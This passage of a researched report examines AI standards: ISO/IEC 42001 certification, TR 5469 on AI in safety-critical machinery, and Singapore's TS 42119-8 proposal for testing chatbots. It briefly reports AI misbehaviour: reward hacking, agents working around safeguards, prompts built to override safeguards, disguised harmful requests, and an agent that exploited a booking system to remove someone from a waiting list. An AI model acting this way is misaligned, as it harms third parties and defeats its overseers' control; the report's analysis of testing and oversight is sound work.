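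An organisation does not have to use every control. It chooses the ones it needs to address its risks, checks them against Annex A to make sure that it has missed nothing necessary, and adds controls of its own if it needs them. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* correctly says that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", but an auditor can question the reason for any omission. Annex B gives guidance on applying each control, and organisations may depart from it without giving reasons in the statement.

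### The companion standards

ISO and IEC have published more detailed documents on parts of this process. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) sets out a method for assessing how an individual AI system affects people, society and the environment. A company can follow either document but cannot be certified for doing so (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025).

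Risk assessment and impact assessment overlap, but they can produce different results. A recruitment tool that rejects qualified older applicants might pose little financial risk to its maker and still seriously harm them. Under 42001, the maker has to consider the results of the impact assessment, as well as its own losses, when it assesses its risks.

ISO/IEC 42006, also from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Private certification bodies inspect companies, not ISO itself, and an accreditation body checks the certifiers' competence. Anda Bologa of CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that the UK Accreditation Service accredited its first certifier for 42001, BSI, in January 2026. BSI also casts Britain's vote on AI standards. Amazon and Google obtained their certificates in 2024, before ISO and IEC published 42006.

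### An invented company seeks a certificate

Oakvale, an imaginary company with 80 employees, sells software that sorts patients' messages to their doctors by urgency. It builds the software around a language model licensed from a larger developer. Oakvale first decides on the scope of its management system. It includes the message sorter but leaves out an unreleased experimental diagnosis tool, so the certificate will not cover that tool.

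Oakvale's managers adopt an AI policy, name the people responsible and set criteria for acceptable risk. They decide that the software may wrongly mark at most 1 urgent message in 200 as routine. In the impact assessment, staff find that patients who write in poor English face a higher risk of such errors. They also realise that a busy practice might misuse the software by never reading the messages at the bottom of the list.

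The company then chooses its controls. It will test each new version on messages from people with different levels of English, keep logs, and tell customers about serious errors within a day. It adds a control of its own, a weekly check in which a doctor reads 100 messages the software has marked as routine. In the statement of applicability, it excludes the control on data preparation because it does not train the model. A director approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk. Oakvale runs the system for several months to build records, audits itself and holds a management review.

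The first external audit has two stages under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. In stage one, the auditors read Oakvale's documents and judge whether the company is ready. In stage two, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what its documents say. They pick a version from March and find no record of the language test. This is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement. Oakvale runs the missing test, finds that a new employee did not know the rule, and changes its release procedure so that nobody can publish a version without a test result. The certification body then issues the certificate.

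Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*. This yearly audit is shorter than the first audit and covers only part of the system. Oakvale might release dozens of versions between two visits, and the auditors would see the records of only a few. To keep its certificate after the third year, the company has to pass a fuller audit.

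### Which developers hold certificates

The certificates of the large AI developers differ a good deal in scope:

- AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate in November 2024 for four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe.
- Google's covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Manfra (2024), Google Cloud's head of risk and compliance, announced the certification that December.
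- Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate for its AI management system in January 2025, from the certification body Schellman. On a help page, Anthropic lists it among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its programming interface.
- Microsoft has one for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. The certification body Mastermind issued another for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot, according to Microsoft.
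- IBM's covers the management system for its open Granite language models, as Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, explain.
- OpenAI's *Security & privacy* gives the widest description, covering the company's consumer and business AI products and models.

A customer needs to read a certificate's scope before relying on it. Amazon Bedrock, for example, offers models from several developers. AWS's certificate concerns how AWS manages that service and does not certify other companies' models. It can also be hard to tell whether a certificate covers a particular product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which products fall under each of several security and privacy frameworks, but the table has no column for 42001.

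### What a certificate shows

Suppose Oakvale had set its error limit at 1 urgent message in 20. In a test with 1,000 urgent messages, it would accept 50 errors instead of 5. The auditors could ask how this limit fits the company's policy, the law and the impact assessment. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no error limit of its own, so Oakvale could get the same certificate with the looser limit.

The control on verification and validation requires an organisation to define its tests and specify criteria for their use. The guidance lets the organisation set its own acceptable error rates. If a system misses its targets, the organisation should reconsider or manage the shortcomings, but the guidance does not rule out releasing the system. An AI safety institute could help without any change to the standard. A developer could adopt an institute's evaluation as one of its tests, and auditors could check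 that the developer had run it and acted on the result.

A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has a process for managing AI risks and that auditors found the company following it. It does not show that a model passed any particular safety test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, and adds that 42006, which is written for certifiers, itself states that a certificate does not attest that a system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI in physical machines such as robotaxis, proposes that auditors keep their finding on whether the company meets 42001 and add a separate technical diagnosis of the system. A certificate also does not prove compliance with the European Union's AI Act, which relies on standards written for its specific legal duties.

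On an ISO 9001 certificate it issued to Google, the certifier EY CertifyPoint declined to give "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization being certified". It cited the limits of checking only samples, and those limits apply equally to 42001 audits.

Publicity about certificates is often less careful. Anthropic accurately described its certificate as independent validation of a framework for managing risks, but also hoped it would assure the public of the company's "strong commitment to AI safety". A certificate is weak evidence of that, since a company might seek one mainly because its customers ask for it. Windows Report's headline, "Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues", called an audit of AI management a security audit, which could easily lead readers to conclude that the auditors had tried to break into Copilot.

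### Process standards and performance standards

One reply to this criticism is that other high-risk industries also start with disciplined processes. Airlines have to run safety management systems, and medical device makers need quality management systems. A company that does not record its tests will struggle to investigate an accident or prove that a repair worked. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that standards "gave us structure" for managing risks, data security and privacy.

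The comparison supports combining management systems with technical requirements. An airline's aircraft have to meet technical requirements, and many medical devices have to pass electrical and mechanical tests. In aviation the technical requirements came first. The United States began certifying aircraft as airworthy in the 1920s, while the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted its annex on safety management only in 2013.

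A stronger argument for process standards is that nobody yet knows which performance figures to require. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) finds that auditors lack robust tools and metrics for AI and that existing auditing frameworks differ in scope and method. No single error rate could suit both a film recommender and software that sorts patients' messages. A fixed test can also lose its value once developers train their models to pass it. Under 42001, a company can change its tests as its products change, without waiting for SC 42.

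Assessors can also examine an individual system without setting one pass mark for all systems. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which works like a long questionnaire. Assessors go through a system's technical characteristics step by step and collect evidence that it meets the requirements for trustworthiness. This takes more work for each system than an audit of the organisation, but it would be much more likely to reveal that Oakvale's software fails on messages in poor English.

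The reliability of any audit also depends on who does it. A company seeking a 42001 certificate chooses and pays its certifier, so the certifier has a commercial reason to keep the client happy. According to *Can AI be Auditable?*, AI auditing still lacks basic conditions for independence, such as disclosure of conflicts of interest and rotation of audit firms. Separately, Bologa warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors, especially if they need to meet both 42001 and European standards.

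### Evidence on the effects of certification

There seems to be no published study of whether certification to 42001 makes AI systems safer. Companies have published audit results. AWS completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, and the 2026 audit of Microsoft 365 Copilot found no nonconformities, according to Windows Report. Either good management or lenient auditing could produce such results. They measure whether a company meets the standard, not how often its AI causes harm.

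Research on older management standards gives a rough idea of what to expect. David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is about quality, so a standard that deals directly with risk might do more for safety. But well-run companies may be more likely to seek certificates, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference the standard causes.

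A similar study of AI would have to compare incidents at certified and uncertified developers. Companies would need to report incidents in the same way, and a suitable comparison group would be hard to find because so many of the largest American developers are already certified.

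## ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440, on AI in safety-critical machines

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 can choose its own limit on errors. IEC is stricter about dangerous machinery and publishes a scale of maximum failure rates for the devices that protect people from it. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, SC 42's technical report on using AI in such devices. A technical report cannot contain requirements, so a second group of experts is now writing requirements in a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

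### Safety as protection that works when needed

TR 5469 takes its definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", from IEC's older standards. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical Indian edition, also contains IEC's definition of harm, which covers injury and damage to health, property or the environment. Engineers first try to make the machine itself less dangerous, then add guards and protective devices and warn users about any remaining risk. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on those protective devices working correctly.

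A safety function brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives two examples, the emergency stop and the protective stop. A worker triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button, while a protective stop acts automatically, for instance when someone walks too close to a robot.

IEC 61508 is the basic standard on functional safety. According to *AI at work* (2021), the more specialised standards for machinery and for process plants derive from it. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a permitted range of failure rates. The ranges depend on whether a machine needs the function at most once a year or more often:

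| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failure each time | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

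Suppose a factory has 1,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year, or 4 million hours in total. If their protective stops meet SIL 2, it should expect fewer than four dangerous failures a year across all the robots. Most of these would injure nobody, because a person would also have to be in the way at that moment.

The figures in the table describe random hardware failures, such as a worn relay. Software does not wear out, and a programming error causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. IEC 61508 therefore sets rules for developing software, and these become stricter at higher levels. For example, developers trace each safety requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it and to a test.

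### Why learned models fit badly

These rules assume that engineers can write down what the software should do. They cannot do this fully for a task like detecting every pedestrian, because nobody can list everything a pedestrian might look like, including a person in a wheelchair. Machine learning uses training data in place of a full specification. Reading the program does not help much either, because a neural network's behaviour depends on a huge number of learned values that no reviewer can check one by one.

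Engineers also cannot test each precaution separately. If they add images of wheelchair users to the training data, the network may become worse at recognising people who carry boxes. The network can also perform worse when a factory changes its lamps or replaces a camera, because the new images differ from those in training. Retraining may solve that problem, but it weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

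A company relying on statistical testing alone would need about 3 million hours without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a protective stop has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Running day and night, one robot would take more than 340 years to reach that total, and 1,000 robots would take about four months. The result would apply only to conditions like those of the trial, and a retrained network might need a new trial.

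Older standards mostly avoided the problem. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and some functional safety standards forbid AI altogether. *AI at work* notes that a 2020 ISO and IEC report on trustworthy AI only pointed designers to classic safety functions such as light barriers.

### Usage levels and technology classes

In TR 5469, SC 42 classifies AI by its role in a machine and by how well engineers can assure it with known methods. The role determines the usage level:

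| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example with a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network detects a person and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no such decisions | A model reports that the camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool produces the logic for the stop |
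| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | An AI tool helps to design a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model slows the arm when people approach, so the stop acts less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model counts finished parts on a separate computer |

The technology class depends on the available methods. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. A simple formula whose values an engineer chose by hand might qualify. Class II technology meets the standards only in part, but engineers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. For Class III, SC 42 knew of no adequate methods when it published the report. One product can contain technology from more than one class. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the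 trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

There is no accepted way to use Class III technology at levels A1 to C. At level D the class does not matter, because the machine's protection does not depend on the AI. Level D is also the only level at which a model may keep learning while in use.

Deciding whether a system belongs in Class II or Class III requires judgement. SC 42 works through two examples, a car and a warehouse robot, and puts the neural networks of both in Class II because it can name methods for each property they need. But naming a method does not show that it works well enough. The criteria for the warehouse robot include performance measures for single pixels and whole images, but no required values.

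### A camera that stops a robot arm

Suppose a factory wants to remove the fence around a robot arm. A camera sends images to a neural network, which finds people in view and estimates their distance. Ordinary software then stops the motor if someone is too close. The network is at level A1 because its output determines whether the arm stops. It is Class II if the engineers can find suitable methods. They can assess the ordinary software and the motor control under existing standards.

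The factory could instead install a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm when anything breaks a beam, and use the camera only to slow the arm as people approach. The network would then be at level C. If the network missed someone, the curtain would still stop the arm, provided the engineers had positioned it for an arm moving at full speed. But the curtain would also stop the arm for a passing trolley, which a good camera system could ignore. The factory has to decide whether fewer interruptions are worth the much harder task of proving the network is safe.

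*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a design that also keeps AI out of the safety function. An AI model predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators, while a separate conventional system carries out any emergency shutdown. The paper puts the model at level D, which is debatable. Operators who trust a wrong prediction might react late, and the shutdown system would then have to act more often. SC 42's example of level C is a change in how often a safety system has to act. The level matters because a model at level C could not keep learning in use.

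### Three stages of evidence

If the factory chooses the camera without the light curtain, its engineers need more evidence than existing standards require. TR 5469 organises this work around three stages, which SC 42 calls the three-stage realisation principle: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from that data and from human expertise, and processing inputs to produce outputs. At each stage, the engineers choose the properties they want, look for ways to achieve them, and set criteria for accepting the results.

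When acquiring images, for example, the engineers would check how dust or electrical noise affects the camera. For training, they would specify the clothing, postures and lighting the images must include, and write rules for labelling them. In SC 42's car example, two people label each image independently, and a third relabels a random 10 per cent. For the output, the engineers would define a correct answer and decide in advance how much testing is enough. They would then combine the evidence into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable by the same criteria as for any other machine.

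SC 42 recommends basing the tests on an analysis of hazards, not on accuracy alone. A network could recognise 99.9 per cent of people and still miss nearly everyone who crouches. For each hazard, the test data should cover all reasonable variations, and small changes to an image should not affect the result.

Testing every combination is often impractical. Five attributes, such as lighting and posture, with four possible values each, give 1,024 combinations. Sixteen well-chosen combinations can include every pair of values at least once, but they might miss a set of three, such as a crouching person in dark clothes under dim light. For more demanding applications, SC 42 suggests that engineers consider covering every set of three. Simulation can produce many of the cases, including ones that would be dangerous to stage, and engineers can then use physical tests to check whether the simulator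 is realistic.

### Safeguards without AI

SC 42 considers it better to design a system that stays safe when the AI fails than only to improve the AI. It describes three main designs:

- A monitor watches the AI and switches to a simpler backup when something looks wrong. The backup may just turn off the power.
- A supervisor restricts the AI to actions that engineers know to be safe, such as moving below a certain speed.
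- Several AI models do the same task and vote on the result.

A monitor may miss an error, because a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Tight limits can restrict the AI so much that it adds nothing. Voting works well only if the models fail independently. If three networks each miss 1 person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, at least two will miss the same person only about 3 times in a million. But if none of their training images showed people crouching, all three could miss the same crouching worker. TR 5469 therefore recommends using different teams, training data and sensors.

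A human supervisor is not always a good substitute. In one of SC 42's examples, a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road cannot understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

### From a report to requirements

SC 42 approved the project for TR 5469 in April 2020, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. In November 2022, its editors, Egawa and Mariani, expected the report to be published the following summer. ISO/IEC's 73-page *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) was due on 9 June 2023 and published on 7 January 2024, almost four years after the project was approved.

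In April 2023, SC 42 had already agreed to hold a ballot on a document with requirements and to form a joint working group with SC 65A, the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508. The group combines AI specialists with engineers who have spent their careers on protective devices. BSI's *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, a notice of the proposal, justifies the project on the grounds that existing standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. Riccardo Mariani, who has worked for the chipmaker Nvidia, became the group's convener. TR 5469 includes several Nvidia products among its examples.

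On 6 May 2024, ISO/IEC replaced the single project with three. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, DIN's German project page for Part 1, manufacturers should use Part 1 alongside the functional safety standards that already apply to their products.

The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Undated catalogue records list Parts 1 and 2 at the start of the preparatory stage (20.00), where they were registered in May 2024. Those records may be out of date, because the hydrogen paper described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October 2026. If the new 36-month limit counts from their registration, all three parts must reach the approval stage by May 2027. In an abstract for a talk on the joint group's work, the safety consultancy exida acknowledges that the work has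 taken longer than expected and suggests that crucial methods may still be missing. If they are, faster procedures would not help much.

In the meantime, the group behind ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles, has drawn on TR 5469, according to BSI's notice. IEC is revising IEC 61508 for the first time since 2010 and says the scope of the new edition will clarify the position of AI. The final vote on the revised second part was due to close on 13 November 2026.

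### General-purpose models and the other meaning of safety

The usage levels can also help a company that connects a general-purpose model to a machine. If a language model can open valves in a chemical plant, for example, an independent shutdown system should keep the pressure within limits whatever the model does. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how often an AI agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation, and whether people can interrupt it. These measurements could be used as evidence in a functional safety analysis, and AI safety institutes have the skills to make them.

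The approach becomes much less useful when a model has no fixed task. Engineers can list the hazards of a robot arm because they know its reach, its speed and where it will work. The users of a general-purpose model choose its tasks after release, so its developer cannot make a similar list. Failure rates can also understate the risk when people attack a system. If a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one request in a million, an attacker who finds that request can use it repeatedly.

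Capable agents create a further difficulty because, unlike a valve, they may find ways around a safeguard. TR 5469 touches on this problem when it discusses reward hacking, where an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a camera system rewarded for detecting people might follow the same people around and miss an accident elsewhere. The report also covers inputs that attackers design to fool a model, but not how to control malicious action in a cyberattack.

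At the AI Seoul Summit, "safety" had a different meaning, because governments were concerned about models that could evade human oversight or help terrorists acquire weapons. A language model could meet every functional safety requirement for its job in a factory and still be able to explain how to make a pathogen. A standard on "AI safety" may therefore cover only one of these problems. *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) lists functional safety among the subjects that SC 42's trustworthiness group had addressed, but lists "Safety (in general)" as outstanding. SC 42 now has a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models.

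## ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, Singapore's proposal for testing generative AI

James Gealy, who leads that preliminary work on the safety of AI models, also edits an SC 42 project that is further along, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8. It will describe how to test chatbots and other systems that take in text and produce text. Singapore proposed the project after its government had built several testing tools, so we can trace how a government's testing practice reached ISO.

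### Singapore's national tools

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency, says its AI Verify toolkit dates from 2023. The toolkit tests what IMDA calls traditional AI, such as a model that scores loan applications, for fairness, robustness and whether people can understand its decisions. That year, IMDA also set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop testing tools with companies. The foundation now has more than 200 members, including Google, IBM and Microsoft.

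Language models need different tests because their answers are open-ended. On 31 May 2024, ten days after the AI Seoul Summit opened, IMDA released Project Moonshot, a free tool for testing them, according to *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024), a note by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. Moonshot combines benchmarking with red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with criteria for marking the answers. In red teaming, people or other models try to make the system fail, adapting their approach to its responses.

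IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is the newest of the tools behind the ISO project. It is a set of voluntary guidelines for testing whole applications, such as a bank's customer service chatbot, not only the language model inside them. The kit covers five risks: false statements, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts that attackers design to override an application's safeguards.

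IMDA drew on trials by more than 30 companies. In one, the British testing company Advai examined CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that uses an AI agent to check possible scams. Advai began with public benchmarks, including 300 prompts from one and 100 from another. These gave a quick first impression but did not reflect the misinformation that circulates on WhatsApp. Advai therefore had people write another 386 prompts, which it needed to find weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

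### The vote, the plenary and the latest stage

Singapore took its proposal to ISO before it had finished the kit. The ballot closed on 10 June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's record, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*. IMDA accepted public comments on a draft of the kit until 25 June, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board. DIN gives 12 September 2025 as the start of the ISO project.

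SC 42 held its 17th plenary, its first in South-East Asia, in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026. On the opening day, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, the country's national body in ISO, issued *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). They announced that Singapore "has put forward a new international standard" for the plenary to discuss, although the ballot on the proposal had closed ten months earlier. They also called it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. SmartCitiesWorld repeated that description, and MLex ran the headline *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing*.

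The project is for a technical specification rather than a full International Standard, and the text was still an early draft. The plenary gave Singapore a chance to win support for the project among the national bodies that attended. The hosts also ran a training workshop with ANSI for South-East Asian countries, and ISO held one for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries. ISO, IEC and ITU had promised more such capacity building in Seoul the previous December.

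In June 2026, ISO still listed the project at the start of the preparatory stage (20.00) and noted that a working group had prepared a draft. DIN's listing from July shows no further progress. If the new 36-month limit runs from September 2025, the project must reach the approval stage by September 2028, and this deadline cannot be extended.

### What the document will cover

The full title of Part 8 is "Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI". Quality here "encompasses safety", so the document will cover tests of whether a chatbot summarises a contract correctly and tests of whether it will explain how to make a bomb. Image generators and voice assistants are outside its scope.

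Part 8 will cover red teaming only through prompts. Singapore's reason, given on the BSI page that invited comments on the proposal, is that governments and companies mostly work this way at present. The document leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's outputs.

Singapore also cited work by AI safety institutes, including the Network's joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025, the Japanese institute's guide to red teaming, and Inspect, the British institute's testing software.

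The proposed document will set objectives for a good assessment but will not include "specific quantitative technical details", such as a minimum number of prompts. Yet Singapore also wants different testers to get comparable results, which is difficult if they can make very different choices.

### What two laboratories have to settle

Two laboratories need to settle at least six matters before anyone can compare their scores. IMDA gives advice on all of them in the Starter Kit, though much of it leaves room for judgement:

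| Matter | What the laboratories have to settle | IMDA's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Which tasks and harms to include, and what counts as an acceptable answer | Match the application's purpose and include rare cases |
| Prompts | The exact wording, and any standing instructions to the model | Vary the phrasing, and imitate both ordinary and malicious users |
| Sampling | How many prompts to use, in what mix, and how often to repeat them | Use at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one |
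| Graders | Who or what judges the answers | Have human experts check a sample of automated judgements |
| Uncertainty | How far chance could have changed the score | Repeat the test, and calculate the variance and confidence intervals |
| Reporting | What to publish besides the overall score | Break results down by category, and document any change to the pass mark |

Graders are a particular problem. A simple program that searches for forbidden words gives the same verdict every time, but it misses harmful answers in unusual spelling. A language model can interpret the answer, but it may change its verdict from one run to the next or favour longer answers. Users who follow *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the AI Verify Foundation's guide to Moonshot, choose the number of prompts, connect a model to act as judge and receive a grade from A to E. Two users could both use the tool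 correctly and still get different grades for the same application because they made different choices.

Sample size is also easy to get wrong. IMDA says that detecting a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 99.99 per cent confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. If failures are independent, it would take about 92,000, because 10,000 prompts give only a 63 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Experts from many countries would have a good chance of catching such a mistake during ISO's comment rounds.

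### The same chatbot under two protocols

Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 5 per cent of plain requests for harmful information. It does so for 20 per cent of disguised requests, such as a question presented as dialogue for a novel. Two laboratories each send it 200 prompts and get exactly these rates, but they use different mixes of prompts and different graders:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
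|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 160, with 8 unsafe answers | 40, with 2 unsafe answers |
| Disguised requests | 40, with 8 unsafe answers | 160, with 32 unsafe answers |
| Actual unsafe answers | 16 | 34 |
| Grader's errors | Misses 4 unsafe answers | Wrongly flags 6 safe answers |
| Reported score | 12 of 200, or 6% unsafe | 40 of 200, or 20% unsafe |

A customer who accepts at most 10 per cent would buy the chatbot after reading A's report and reject it after reading B's. Chance does not explain the difference, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals, about 3.5 to 10 per cent for A and 15 to 26 per cent for B, do not overlap. More prompts would narrow each interval but would not bring the two figures closer together.

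Repeating requests can also change the score. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing an unsafe answer, a laboratory that sends each plain request five times and counts a failure whenever at least one answer is unsafe would record a failure rate of about 23 per cent.

Part 8 could solve much of this problem without prescribing a mix of prompts. If both laboratories had to report results for plain and disguised requests separately, and correct for their graders' errors, both would report 5 per cent for plain requests and 20 per cent for disguised ones. The customer could then see that the laboratories' results agree, and weigh the two figures according to who will use the chatbot.

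However, B's figure for plain requests would come from only 40 prompts. That is enough under IMDA's guideline for a narrow topic, but two failures in 40 are consistent with a true failure rate from about 1 to 17 per cent. Without a minimum sample size or a limit on uncertainty, both laboratories could follow Part 8 and still produce figures too imprecise to compare.

Red teaming is even harder to standardise, because the number of successful attacks depends on the testers' skill and time. A standard can require testers to record how long they worked, what access they had and which attacks they tried. But if one team finds three weaknesses in a system and a more skilled team finds ten in another, that doesn't show that the first system is safer.

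### The other parts of the series

Part 8 belongs to ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. These four parts are the most relevant:

| Part | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Second final draft, registered in February 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming for all types of AI | Preparatory stage in August 2026 |
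| 8 | Text-to-text systems that use generative AI | Preparatory stage in July 2026 |

ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies the older software testing series ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 to AI. Testers first identify a system's risks and then choose suitable techniques. Part 3 covers methods that complement testing, such as mathematical proof and simulation. Singapore argued that neither part gives specific guidance on assessing text-based generative AI.

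Part 3, which SC 42 used to call TS 17847, has been delayed again. The final vote ran from 18 July to 12 September 2025, but the draft went back to the committee in October, according to iTeh Standards. SC 42 registered a second final draft on 6 February 2026, as ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* shows. ANSI's online shop was still selling it as a draft in August, after the planned publication date of 10 July.

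Part 7 will give guidance on red teaming any kind of AI system. ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* dates its registration to 15 April 2025, and DIN still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026. Part 8 will build on Part 7 and on ISO/IEC 23282, the project on measuring the quality of language systems. Part 8's scope describes both as "existing standards", but neither was finished when Singapore made its proposal. Singapore wants to refer to ISO/IEC 23282 instead of repeating its content. That should prevent contradictions between the documents, but a delay to ISO/IEC 23282 could now hold up Part 8.

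### Who writes Part 8

SC 42 shares the drafting with SC 7, the JTC 1 subcommittee on software and systems engineering, through a joint working group. In November 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed Adam Leon Smith and Stuart Reid, both from the British national body, as the group's convenors.

Gealy, the editor, works for SaferAI, a French non-governmental organisation that studies AI risks. He previously spent fifteen years as an electrical engineer testing and operating spacecraft at Northrop Grumman and Airbus, according to Z/Yen's podcast page *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). An editor has to write what the group agrees, so Gealy cannot impose SaferAI's views. But he chooses the draft wording that the group discusses, which gives civil society more influence than sending comments alone would.

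MLCommons, a benchmarking association and SC 42 liaison, is also contributing to Part 8 and to ISO/IEC 42003, which will give guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001. MLCommons says that Parts 2 and 3 cite its benchmarks as examples. In its late 2025 post, it also says that both parts had reached the publication stage, but Part 3 had not.

MLCommons had already worked with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation to release a French version of AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark of chatbot safety, in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). In the Starter Kit, IMDA recommends AILuminate to test for content that is harmful or illegal in a Western context, and is developing separate benchmarks for Singapore and the rest of South-East Asia.

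MLCommons, which publishes benchmarks, is therefore helping to define a good benchmark. It has experience that the working group needs, but it could benefit from criteria that happen to fit its own benchmark, AILuminate. That risk is smaller if the document sets general objectives and requires no particular test. MLCommons says that "standards are made by those in the room", and invites other experts to join through their national bodies.

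### Standardising now or waiting

Singapore argues that it is time to act because testing methods are fragmented and companies, including model developers, are asking for common ones. A market for testing is also forming. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that on 14 October 2026, IMDA announced the first five companies that the AI Verify Foundation had accredited to test other organisations' AI. They include PwC Singapore and Resaro. Each accreditation lasts one year and recognises specific skills, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Customers comparing reports from two of these companies could face the same problem as the buyer of the imaginary chatbot.

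The main objection is that tests may be out of date before ISO and IEC publish the document. IMDA advises readers of its January 2026 kit to check whether anyone has since released better benchmarks. MLCommons says one of the questions it is helping to answer in Part 8 is how to keep benchmarks relevant as AI improves.

The history of the series supports this worry. Genorma's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, dates Part 2's registration to 21 February 2022, about 45 months before publication. At that pace, Part 8 would appear in June 2029, five years after IMDA released Moonshot. The new time limit should prevent such a long wait, because Part 2 took more than 39 months just to reach its final vote.

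A fixed list of prompts would probably be useless after three or four years. Singapore avoids most of that problem by leaving out such details. For example, a rule that laboratories must check their graders against human judgement would apply equally to a benchmark from 2025 and one from 2029, and would still apply if the grader changed. The foundation's guide to Moonshot uses GPT-4o as the grader, while IMDA's 2026 kit gives GPT 5.2 as an example.

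The scope is more likely to become outdated. At the October event, IMDA also launched a starter kit for testing AI agents, to which Singapore's AI Safety Institute contributed. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent in Australia that was assigned to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who read only the agent's final message might have marked the task as a success. With the new kit, testers also examine which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions.

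Part 8 is about systems that answer in text, so it is unlikely to cover such actions in detail. IMDA published guidance on agents only 13 months after the ISO project started, but the kit is voluntary advice from one country.

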